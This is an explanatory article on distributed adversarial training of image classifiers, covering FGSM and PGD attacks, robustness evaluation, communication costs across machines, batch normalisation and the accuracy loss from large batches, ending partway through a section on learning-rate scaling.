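# Distributed adversarial training at scale: large batches, compressed gradients and convergence guarantees

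## What is adversarial training, and why does it need many machines?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, to withstand small input changes chosen to make it fail. Before the network learns from an image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed image. This is one of the few defences that have held up under strong attacks. It is slow because the search usually takes more computing than the learning, so for large image collections researchers have divided the work among dozens or hundreds of processors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of that division in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, and call their method DAT.

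### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and produces a score for each possible class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered every pixel value by the same tiny amount, 0.007 on the network's internal scale, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That amount is the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so a person still sees the same panda. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

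Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a unit in a network sums n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, then moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel value moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise does far less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel, which also makes it poor training data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a network with no special training got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Training on randomly perturbed digits reduced this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

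The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one pixel value. Since 8-bit images have levels from 0 to 255, a budget of 2/255 lets each value move by at most two levels. The notation ‖δ‖∞ means the largest entry of a perturbation δ, ignoring signs, and the set of all perturbations with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. This ball is shaped like a box, and with only two pixel values it would be a square. The budget is a rough stand-in for whether the changed image looks the same to a person. For example, rotating a picture slightly may change some pixel values by more than ε without changing anything a person would care about.

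### The min-max objective

Ordinary training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A forward pass through the network computes the scores and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Each parameter update then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To save time, each update uses the average gradient over a mini-batch, a small random share of the training images. An epoch is one pass through all the images. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues use a mini-batch of 512 on a single machine, so an epoch takes 2,500 updates and their run of 30 epochs takes 75,000.

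Adversarial training changes what the updates try to reduce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, x is an image and y its correct label. 𝒟 is the source of such pairs, in practice the training set, and 𝔼 means the average over it. The loss is ℓ, and δ is the perturbation, which must stay within the budget ε. With the parameters held fixed, the inner maximisation finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss on this image as high as possible. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. Each image has its own δ because the maximum is inside the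 average.

The min-max objective is attractive because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. This holds only for the true maximum, which no practical algorithm is sure to find for a deep network, so every version of adversarial training uses an approximate search. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) both still start from this objective.

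### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, makes one move:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1 where a brighter value would raise the loss, −1 where a darker one would.
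4. Multiply the signs by ε, add them to the image, and cut off any pixel value that falls outside the valid range.

The adversarial image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y)). The added term would be the worst perturbation in the box if the loss were linear in the pixels. A deep network's loss is not linear, so the gradient at the original image may not predict the loss well near the edge of the box.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write it out as a short program, which with a random start runs as follows:

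1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ inside the box.
2. Run x + δ forward and backward through the network to get the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Reset any entry of δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are done, and return x + δ.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss; it is descent on the loss with its sign reversed. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each and limited the change in each pixel value to eight levels. Seven such steps could move a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit.

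Adversarial training runs one of these attacks before each ordinary weight update. For each mini-batch, the attack perturbs every image. The training loop then computes the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction. This assumes that descending the gradient at the perturbations the attack found also lowers the worst-case loss, which needs separate justification.

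To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better on networks like theirs, though it can't rule out an isolated higher maximum that no gradient leads to. When they trained networks against FGSM instead, with large perturbation budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

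### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An ordinary network can have high clean accuracy and robust accuracy near zero. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested a normally trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on ImageNet in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Its clean accuracy was 76.0%, which fell to 0.17% under ten steps of PGD with a budget of two levels.

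Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations that exist, and a weak attack makes the estimate too high. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

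PGD can fail even with many steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing all the network's scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the network's decisions. The defence had 81.3% accuracy on clean inputs. Its accuracy appeared to fall only to 79.7% under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but a mixture of different attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

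The mixture is AutoAttack, now the standard test. Its four attacks have fixed settings, so a tester has nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
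- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The most resistant models were trained with variants of adversarial training. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy of 44.0%, not far below the old PGD figure. PGD scores are therefore usually a few points too high for adversarially trained networks, though they were worthless for some other defences. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and RobustBench, which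 keeps a public ranking of robust models, also accepts results from attacks designed against a particular model.

Zhang and colleagues report all three measures on ImageNet. Their single-machine baseline, a ResNet-50 trained against four-step PGD, has a clean accuracy of 62.70% and a robust accuracy of 40.38% under ten-step PGD and 37.46% under AutoAttack.

### Why ImageNet results are hard to compare

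Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack pushes the image towards one particular wrong class. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows how little the algorithm has to change: targeted FGSM computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it. Targeted attacks can still be much harder, because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as its breeds of dog, and making the network confuse two breeds is much easier than making it label a dog as a teapot.

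Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained and tested ImageNet networks against targeted attacks, with the target class drawn at random and a budget of 16 levels. Set beside untargeted results, their figures look like this:

| Result | Budget | Attacker's goal | Test attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, single-machine baseline | 2/255 | any wrong class | PGD, 10 steps | 40.38% |
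| Croce and Hein, test of an earlier model | 4/255 | any wrong class | AutoAttack | 27.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | about 16/255 | one random class | PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% |

The perturbation budgets in the first and last rows are not directly comparable, even though the ResNet-152's is eight times as large, because it faced targeted attacks and the other model faced untargeted ones. Shafahi and colleagues note that researchers choose smaller budgets for untargeted attacks because these are harder to resist, and there is no way to convert a budget from one setting to the other. A model's score also depends on the strength of the attack. The same ResNet-152 scores 52.5% if the attack stops after ten steps. For the model in the middle row, the original paper had reported 33.38%.

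### The cost of the search

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. K steps therefore need K such pairs of passes per image, run one after another, and one more pair to compute the gradient for the weights. Ordinary training needs only that last pair, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation.

| Attack steps K | Passes per image | Passes per ImageNet epoch |
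|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 1.28 million |
| 1 (FGSM) | 2 | 2.56 million |
| 4 | 5 | 6.4 million |
| 30 | 31 | 39.7 million |

Measured training times roughly match the count of passes. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training against seven-step PGD. That is 6.9 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from the count. The difference may arise because an attack pass can skip computing gradients for the weights.

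The networks also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned the ordinary task well could fail altogether when trained against PGD, giving the same answer for every image. On ImageNet, with a budget of four levels, Shafahi and colleagues gained about four points of both clean and robust accuracy by moving from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-152, for 2.4 times the training time. Their method and that of Wong and colleagues greatly reduce the computation needed for the search on a single machine, with some loss of stability or accuracy in certain settings.

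Full PGD training takes a lot of computation. The single-machine baseline of Zhang and colleagues, with K = 4, took 6,022 seconds per epoch on six graphics processors (GPUs), or about 50 hours for 30 epochs. Xie and colleagues used K = 30 and 110 epochs, or about 4.4 billion passes. Judging by the pass count alone, that would have taken the six-GPU machine about 47 days, even with the smaller ResNet-50. Their training on 128 GPUs, with 32 images on each, took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 for a ResNet-152.

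The K attack steps for a single image must run in order, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Adding processors cannot shorten that sequence. But each image in the min-max objective has its own perturbation, so different machines can attack different images at the same time without communicating. They need to communicate only after the attacks, to combine their gradients into one weight update.

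## How is adversarial training divided among machines?

The usual way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every machine keeps a complete copy of the network and processes its own share of the images. The alternative, model parallelism, splits the network across machines. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2020) note in *A Quantitative Survey of Communication Optimizations in Distributed Deep Learning* that model parallelism is hard to scale because the parts of a network depend heavily on one another.

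DAT uses data parallelism across machines, which Zhang and colleagues call workers. Their main ImageNet runs used six workers with six GPUs each. Each worker stored a sixth of the training images and took 512 of them at every step, so one weight update drew on 3,072 images.

### One training step of DAT

Every worker starts the step with the same weights θ. The step then has three blocks.

1. Each worker draws a mini-batch from its own images and attacks every image in it, with PGD or FGSM. It then runs the perturbed images through the network once more to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This is the worker's local gradient.
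2. The workers combine their local gradients into one average, either through a central server or by exchanging them among themselves.
3. Each worker uses the average to update its own copy of the weights.

With M workers and B images on each, the first two blocks compute

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}_i} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta(x),\, y), \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i$$

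where 𝓑ᵢ is the mini-batch of worker i and δ(x) is the perturbation its attack found for image x. Because every worker contributes equally many images, the average of the local averages is the average over all MB images. One step of DAT therefore makes nearly the same update that a single machine would make with a batch of 3,072. (Batch normalisation is the exception.) The copies began identical and receive identical updates, so they stay identical, and nobody has to send the weights themselves.

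In DAT, workers can compress their gradients before sending them, and the objective can include a weighted loss on clean images or a loss on unlabeled images. Without these options, the objective is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the training images spread over M machines.

### Why the attack needs no communication

The min-max form alone does not make the maximisation local. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has a min-max objective. It consists of two networks: a generator that produces artificial images, and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets*, write the problem as

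$$\min_{u}\,\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,f(u,v;\xi)\,]$$

where u holds the generator's weights, v the discriminator's, and ξ is a random sample of data. There is only one v for the whole data set, so every worker's images bear on it. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, each worker computes gradients for both networks and averages both sets of weights with those of its neighbours. The maximising player adds to the traffic just as the minimising player does.

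In adversarial training, each perturbation belongs to one image. The worker that holds the image also holds its label and a current copy of the weights, which is all the attack requires, so it can compute the perturbation locally and discard it after computing its gradient. A batch of 3,072 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 462 million perturbation values, 18 times the number of weights in a ResNet-50, and none of them has to cross the network.

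The advantage depends on the attacker being able to choose a different perturbation for each image. If a single perturbation had to work on all images, the workers would have to average a gradient after every attack step, as in a GAN.

### Parameter servers and ring all-reduce

The workers still have to average their local gradients. The older method uses a parameter server, a central machine that receives a gradient from every worker and sends back the average or the updated weights. If the gradient takes up G bytes, each of the M workers sends G and receives G, but the server handles 2MG, as Shi and colleagues point out. Splitting the gradient evenly across S servers reduces the load on each to 2MG/S.

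Engineers at Uber ran into this bottleneck with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. *Horovod* (Sergeev and Del Balso, 2018) reports that TensorFlow's standard parameter-server set-up wasted about half the capacity of 128 GPUs. The engineers switched to ring all-reduce, an algorithm that Patarasuk and Yuan described in 2009 and Baidu promoted for deep learning in 2017. Ring all-reduce used 88% of the capacity on two image networks, Inception V3 and ResNet-101.

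All-reduce is the general name for a routine in which every participant contributes an array of numbers and gets back the sum or average of all the arrays. The ring version works like this for M workers:

1. Each worker cuts its gradient into M equal chunks. The workers form a ring, and each one sends only to the next.
2. In each of M − 1 rounds, every worker passes one chunk on, and the next worker adds it to its own version of that chunk. After the last round, each worker has one chunk that is complete, meaning summed over all workers.
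3. In M − 1 further rounds, the workers pass the complete chunks around the ring, and each worker overwrites its partial chunks with them.

Each worker sends 2(M − 1) chunks of size G/M, or 2(M − 1)G/M bytes. This is always less than 2G, so adding workers hardly increases the traffic on any one link. But the number of rounds grows with M, and each round adds a small fixed delay. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs in 32 servers. They used a different all-reduce, which sends the same number of bytes in 2 log₂ M rounds, and found it three times as fast as the ring at that size. With six workers the ring needs only ten rounds, so the delay matters much less.

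DAT's formal description uses a parameter server, but Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments with ring all-reduce. All-reduce is still common practice. *NEURON-Fabric* (2026) describes the all-reduce of full 32-bit gradients as a basic communication path in data-parallel training.

### The cost of one step

If the workers first compute and then communicate, the time for one step is

$$T = (K+1)\,c \;+\; \frac{2(M-1)}{M}\cdot\frac{G}{R}$$

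where K is the number of attack steps, c is the time a worker needs for one forward and backward pass over its share of the batch, and R is the speed of its network link.

A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, so at four bytes each the gradient is about 102 MB. Zhang and colleagues connected their six workers by Ethernet at 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second. Each worker cuts the gradient into six 17 MB chunks and makes ten transfers of one chunk each, 171 MB in total, which takes about 1.4 seconds. With 3,072 images per step, an ImageNet epoch has about 417 steps, so communication should take at least 570 seconds per epoch. Zhang and colleagues measured about 900 seconds, which is plausible because real networks don't quite reach their nominal speed.

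The reported 2,924 MB of data transmitted per step is probably a nominal count and not the ring's actual traffic. It equals about 30 copies of the gradient, which is what six machines would send if each sent its whole gradient directly to the other five. A ring sends ten copies in total. The machines probably didn't use direct exchange, because it would take about four seconds per step on these links, nearly twice the measured time.

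The computing time follows from their single-machine baseline, which took 6,022 seconds for an epoch of 2,500 steps with K = 4. That is 2.4 seconds for five passes, so c is about 0.48 seconds for 512 images on six GPUs. Putting these values into the formula for six workers gives the following estimates:

| Attack steps K | Computing per step | Communication per step | Share of time spent computing | Speed-up over one worker |
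|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 26% | 1.6 times |
| 1 (FGSM) | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 41% | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2.4 s | 1.4 s | 64% | 3.8 times |
| 30 | 14.9 s | 1.4 s | 92% | 5.5 times |

Stronger attacks scale better because each extra attack step adds computation but no network traffic. The FGSM row is probably too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues' one-step baseline, which follows the faster recipe of Wong and colleagues, needed only about 0.6 seconds per step on one machine. Communication therefore takes an even larger share of the time.

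Shi and colleagues define a model's intensity as the number of arithmetic operations per image and per parameter, and show that the ratio of communication to computing falls as either the intensity or the batch size rises. Adversarial training multiplies the intensity by about K + 1 without changing the number of parameters. Their example of low intensity is BERT-Large, a language model with 336 million parameters, which they trained in the ordinary way on four GPUs in one server. Each step took 163 milliseconds of computing and 441 of communication, so four GPUs were only 1.08 times as fast as one.

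A high share of computing time is not a reason to choose a stronger attack. With K = 30, a training step takes about 16 seconds instead of 4, and the extra attack steps sometimes add little robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on perturbed ImageNet images with a budget of 16 levels and targeted attacks. Cutting the attack steps from 30 to 5 reduced computation to about a fifth, while accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack fell from 39.2% to 35.9%.

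The formula also assumes that communication and computation never overlap, which is too pessimistic for most modern software. The backward pass produces the gradient layer by layer, starting from the last layer, so workers can begin averaging the last layers while they compute the earlier ones. PyTorch, the most widely used deep-learning library, groups the gradient into buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full. But communication can overlap only with the one backward pass that produces the weight gradient. *From promise to practice* (2024) points out that in all-reduce training the next forward pass cannot begin until the workers have the complete average. The next attack begins with that forward pass, so none of its steps, however many it has, can run while the gradients are in transit. In the example above, overlap could save less than half a second of the 1.4 seconds.

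The good scaling of strong attacks is mainly an advantage for people with slow networks. Goyal and colleagues calculated that hiding the whole all-reduce behind a ResNet-50's 120-millisecond backward pass would require about 15 gigabits per second, and their network provided 50. At 50 gigabits per second, the 1.4 seconds in the table would fall to about 0.03, and even ordinary training would spend about 95% of its time computing. Links inside a single modern server are faster still. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), a study of underground reservoirs, puts the all-reduce of an 800 MB gradient at around a millisecond on Nvidia's current links.

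On a slow network, the batch also has to grow with the number of workers. Suppose the six workers shared one batch of 512 images. Each would compute for 0.4 seconds and then communicate for 1.4, so a step would take 1.8 seconds, compared with 2.4 on a single machine. Adding more workers could never double the single-machine speed, because communication would still take 1.4 seconds. Giving each worker its own 512 images means the workers spend a larger share of their time computing, but it cuts the number of weight updates per epoch from 2,500 to 417.

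### The first ImageNet runs

Large batches were part of distributed adversarial training from the start. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet using 50 machines that each processed 32 images per step, for a total batch of 1,600. On each machine they replaced 16 of the 32 images with perturbed versions and gave these a lower weight in the loss. They trained for about 150,000 steps, or nearly 190 passes through ImageNet.

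Their attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They avoided ordinary FGSM because it uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. A network trained on the resulting images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation and then do better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they call label leaking. They also drew a different budget for each image, between 0 and 16 levels, because networks trained with one fixed budget resisted only attacks with that budget.

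The adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of the images correctly under the kind of one-step attack it had trained on, with a budget of 16 levels, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained network. Under an iterative version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

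Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to report PGD training on ImageNet. They used 50 workers, each with one GPU and 32 images, three backup workers and 17 parameter servers, and training took about six days. By Shi and colleagues' formula, each server handled the equivalent of about six gradients per step, where a single server would have handled 100. Kannan and colleagues also tried asynchronous updates, in which workers do not wait for each other. Slow workers then sent gradients computed from outdated weights, and training converged poorly. DAT and the other systems described here are all synchronous.

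Kannan and colleagues used plain PGD training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, and their network reached only 3.9% accuracy under their strongest attack. They raised this to 27.9% by adding a loss term that penalizes differences between the network's scores for a clean image and its perturbed version. When Xie and Yuille repeated the method on 48 GPUs, their network reached 38.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 2.1% under 2,000 steps. Changing one setting at a time, they found that raising the number of GPUs to 128 made no significant difference, while raising the number of attack steps during training from 10 to 30 increased accuracy under 2,000-step PGD from 3.3% to 23.0%.

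*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, by Xie, Wu and colleagues, used 30 attack steps on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The total batch was 4,096 images, and training followed Goyal and colleagues' recipe for batches of that size. The training times work out at about 4.0 seconds per training step for a ResNet-101 and 5.4 for a ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues argue that computing dominated these runs because of the 30 attack steps, whereas communication time also mattered in their own runs, which used four attack steps and a slow network. The table above supports that argument. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), by a different group, later used nearly the same set-up but selected a separate budget for each image. Training took 78 hours for a ResNet-101 and 94 for a ResNet-152 on 128 GPUs.

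### Batch normalisation

Most networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, which makes the loss on an image depend partly on the other images in the batch, a dependence the account so far has ignored. A ResNet represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records where some pattern occurs. During training, batch normalisation takes all the values of one channel across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This makes deep networks much easier to train. At test time there may be no batch, so the network uses a fixed mean and variance collected during training.

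The output for one image therefore depends on which other images are in its batch. In adversarial training, perturbing one image can slightly change the loss on its neighbours, so the attacks on them are no longer fully separate. In a distributed run, someone also has to decide which images to normalise together. Wu and Johnson (2021) explain in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that the major software libraries by default compute the mean and variance on each GPU from only that GPU's images. If 256 GPUs take 32 images each, every GPU normalises over its own 32 images even though the weight update uses all 8,192.

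Goyal and colleagues argue that each GPU should compute batch normalisation statistics from its own images, and not just to save communication. Means and variances are noisier in smaller groups of images, and the network learns in the presence of that noise, so changing the group size changes the loss function that training minimises. If each GPU keeps 32 images, adding GPUs only increases the number of groups in an update, and the loss function stays the same.

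Adversarial training adds a practical reason to keep separate batch-normalisation statistics on each GPU. If the workers shared their means and variances, they would have to communicate at every batch-normalisation layer in every forward pass. A ResNet-50 has dozens of these layers, and an attack that used the shared values would go through them K times before computation of the weight gradient began. With separate statistics, the attack needs no communication between GPUs.

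Whether the images in a group are clean or perturbed also matters. Kurakin and colleagues recommended putting both kinds into each batch, but Xie and Yuille found that this can greatly reduce robustness. Their ResNet-152 reached 20.9% accuracy under 2,000-step PGD when trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, and 39.2% when they removed the clean ones. Their explanation is that the two kinds of image produce clearly different means and variances inside the network, so statistics computed over the mixture suit neither. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same difference in means and variances between a ResNet-26 trained only on clean ImageNet images and another trained only on perturbed ones.

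Two further experiments make the explanation convincing. In the first, Xie and Yuille kept the clean images in training but gave the network separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, sharing all other weights. The network scored 38.3% under the same attack using the layers for perturbed images, and 79.3% on clean images using the layers for clean ones, about the same as a normally trained network. It can't achieve both accuracies at once, because nobody knows in advance whether an incoming image has been attacked. In the second experiment, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. Training on the mixture of clean and perturbed images then gave 39.0% under attack and 67.5% on clean images, compared with 62.3% on clean images for the network trained only on perturbed ones.

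The harm from mixing clean and perturbed images seems to depend on how different they are. Xie and Yuille did not see this harm with a budget of 8 levels, and other groups had trained on mixed images without trouble on small data sets such as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of only 2 levels on ImageNet, and with the clean-image loss switched off, their batches contain only perturbed images anyway.

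Large batches also cause a problem at test time. The fixed means and variances are usually running averages updated once per training step, so larger batches mean fewer updates. Wu and Johnson trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a batch of 8,192 and tested it after 30 of 100 epochs. Its error rate was 52.8% with the running averages and 39.4% when they recomputed the statistics from a few thousand training images. By the end of training, the difference was only 0.3 points. A larger mismatch may remain in adversarially trained networks. Xie and Yuille found that the variances in some channels still differed from their running averages at the end of training, and they gained 3.0 points of robust accuracy by using the running averages in the last ten epochs of training as well as at test time.

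In DAT, each worker splits 512 images over six GPUs, about 85 on each, whether there is one worker or six. If Zhang and colleagues kept the default of computing batch normalisation statistics separately on each GPU, the number of images normalised together was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain any loss of accuracy when they went from one worker to six.

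## Why does accuracy fall when the batch grows, and what restores it?

With 512 images on each of six workers, DAT makes about 12,500 weight updates in 30 epochs, a sixth of the single machine's 75,000. In general, M workers make the batch M times larger, which divides the number of updates by M for a fixed number of epochs. Training for M times as many epochs would restore the number of updates, but it would use up all the time the extra machines save.

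A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but this only partly makes up for the smaller number of updates. The gradient of a mini-batch is the gradient over the whole training set plus sampling noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Going from 512 images to 3,072 therefore reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, while the number of updates falls by a factor of six.

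When Zhang and colleagues spread ordinary adversarial training over six machines, the clean accuracy of their ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 62.70% to 57.09%, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 40.38% to 34.02%. Researchers noticed the same problem in non-adversarial training in the 1990s, and most of the evidence about its causes comes from studies of that kind of training.

### Sharp minima

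One explanation is that large batches lead the network to a kind of solution that generalizes poorly. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on images or speech, once with a batch of 256 and once with a batch of a tenth of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. Every run continued until the loss stopped improving. Both versions usually fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch version was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data.

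Keskar and colleagues then measured how sensitive each solution was to small changes in its weights. They searched a small box around the final weights for the point with the highest training loss, much as PGD searches a box around an image. The large-batch networks were between 9 and 220 times as sensitive as the small-batch ones. A minimum is called sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if it rises slowly. The test data have a slightly different loss surface from the training data, and at a sharp minimum that difference can mean a much higher loss. They suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients keeps pushing the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one.

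One of their experiments shows that this is more than a correlation. They saved a network after every epoch of small-batch training, then continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while copies from later epochs ended in flatter minima with good accuracy. Large batches therefore seem to do most of their harm early, before the network has found a flat region.

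However, sharpness is an unreliable measure. Multiplying all the weights leading into a unit by a constant and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same constant doesn't change the function a typical network computes, but it can make the measured sharpness arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection, and Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) mention it in *Train longer, generalize better* and offer a different explanation for the drop in accuracy.

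### Too few updates

Hoffer and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved from their starting point during the early phase of training, when the learning rate (the factor that multiplies the gradient in each update) is high. The distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, at a roughly similar pace for all batch sizes. A large-batch run makes fewer updates than a small-batch run over the same number of epochs, so it stops closer to the starting point. In earlier experiments by Keskar and colleagues, small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch ones.

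If the missing updates cause the loss of accuracy, then restoring them should remove it. Hoffer and colleagues tested this by raising the batch from 128 to 4,096 for a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 and adding one remedy at a time:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch 128 | 92.83% |
| Batch 4,096, no other change | 86.10% |
| plus a higher learning rate | 89.30% |
| plus batch normalisation over groups of 128 images | 90.50% |
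| plus 32 times as many epochs, for the same number of updates | 93.07% |

They ran the same test on five other pairs of network and data set. With the number of updates restored, four of the large-batch networks did slightly better than their small-batch counterparts and the fifth was 0.1 points worse.

This is stronger evidence than the sharpness measurements, because it comes from changing the suspected cause. It seems to conflict with Keskar and colleagues' runs, which had no limit on the number of updates. But Hoffer and colleagues found that training at a high learning rate kept improving final accuracy long after validation error levelled off, so a run that ends when progress seems to stop may end too early. The two explanations are also compatible, because Hoffer and colleagues assume that flat minima generalise better and argue that the weights need many updates to travel far enough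 to reach one.

Training longer to make up for the lost updates saves no time, and it may also harm adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained too long against PGD attacks begin to lose robust accuracy on test images, so stopping early is a standard precaution. DAT's 30 epochs on ImageNet are probably too few for this to matter. The useful remedies help the network learn more from each update, and the first is adjusting the learning rate.

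### Scaling the learning rate

The most common remedy is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch grows by a factor of k. If the weights barely move during k small-batch steps, the gradient stays nearly the same, and together the steps move the weights by kη times the average gradient, where η is the original learning rate. One step on the combined batch with a rate of kη makes nearly the same move. The variance of the noise also matches. The larger batch divides the gradient's variance by k and the larger rate multiplies it by k², so the large step has k times the variance of one small step, as does the sum of k independent small steps.

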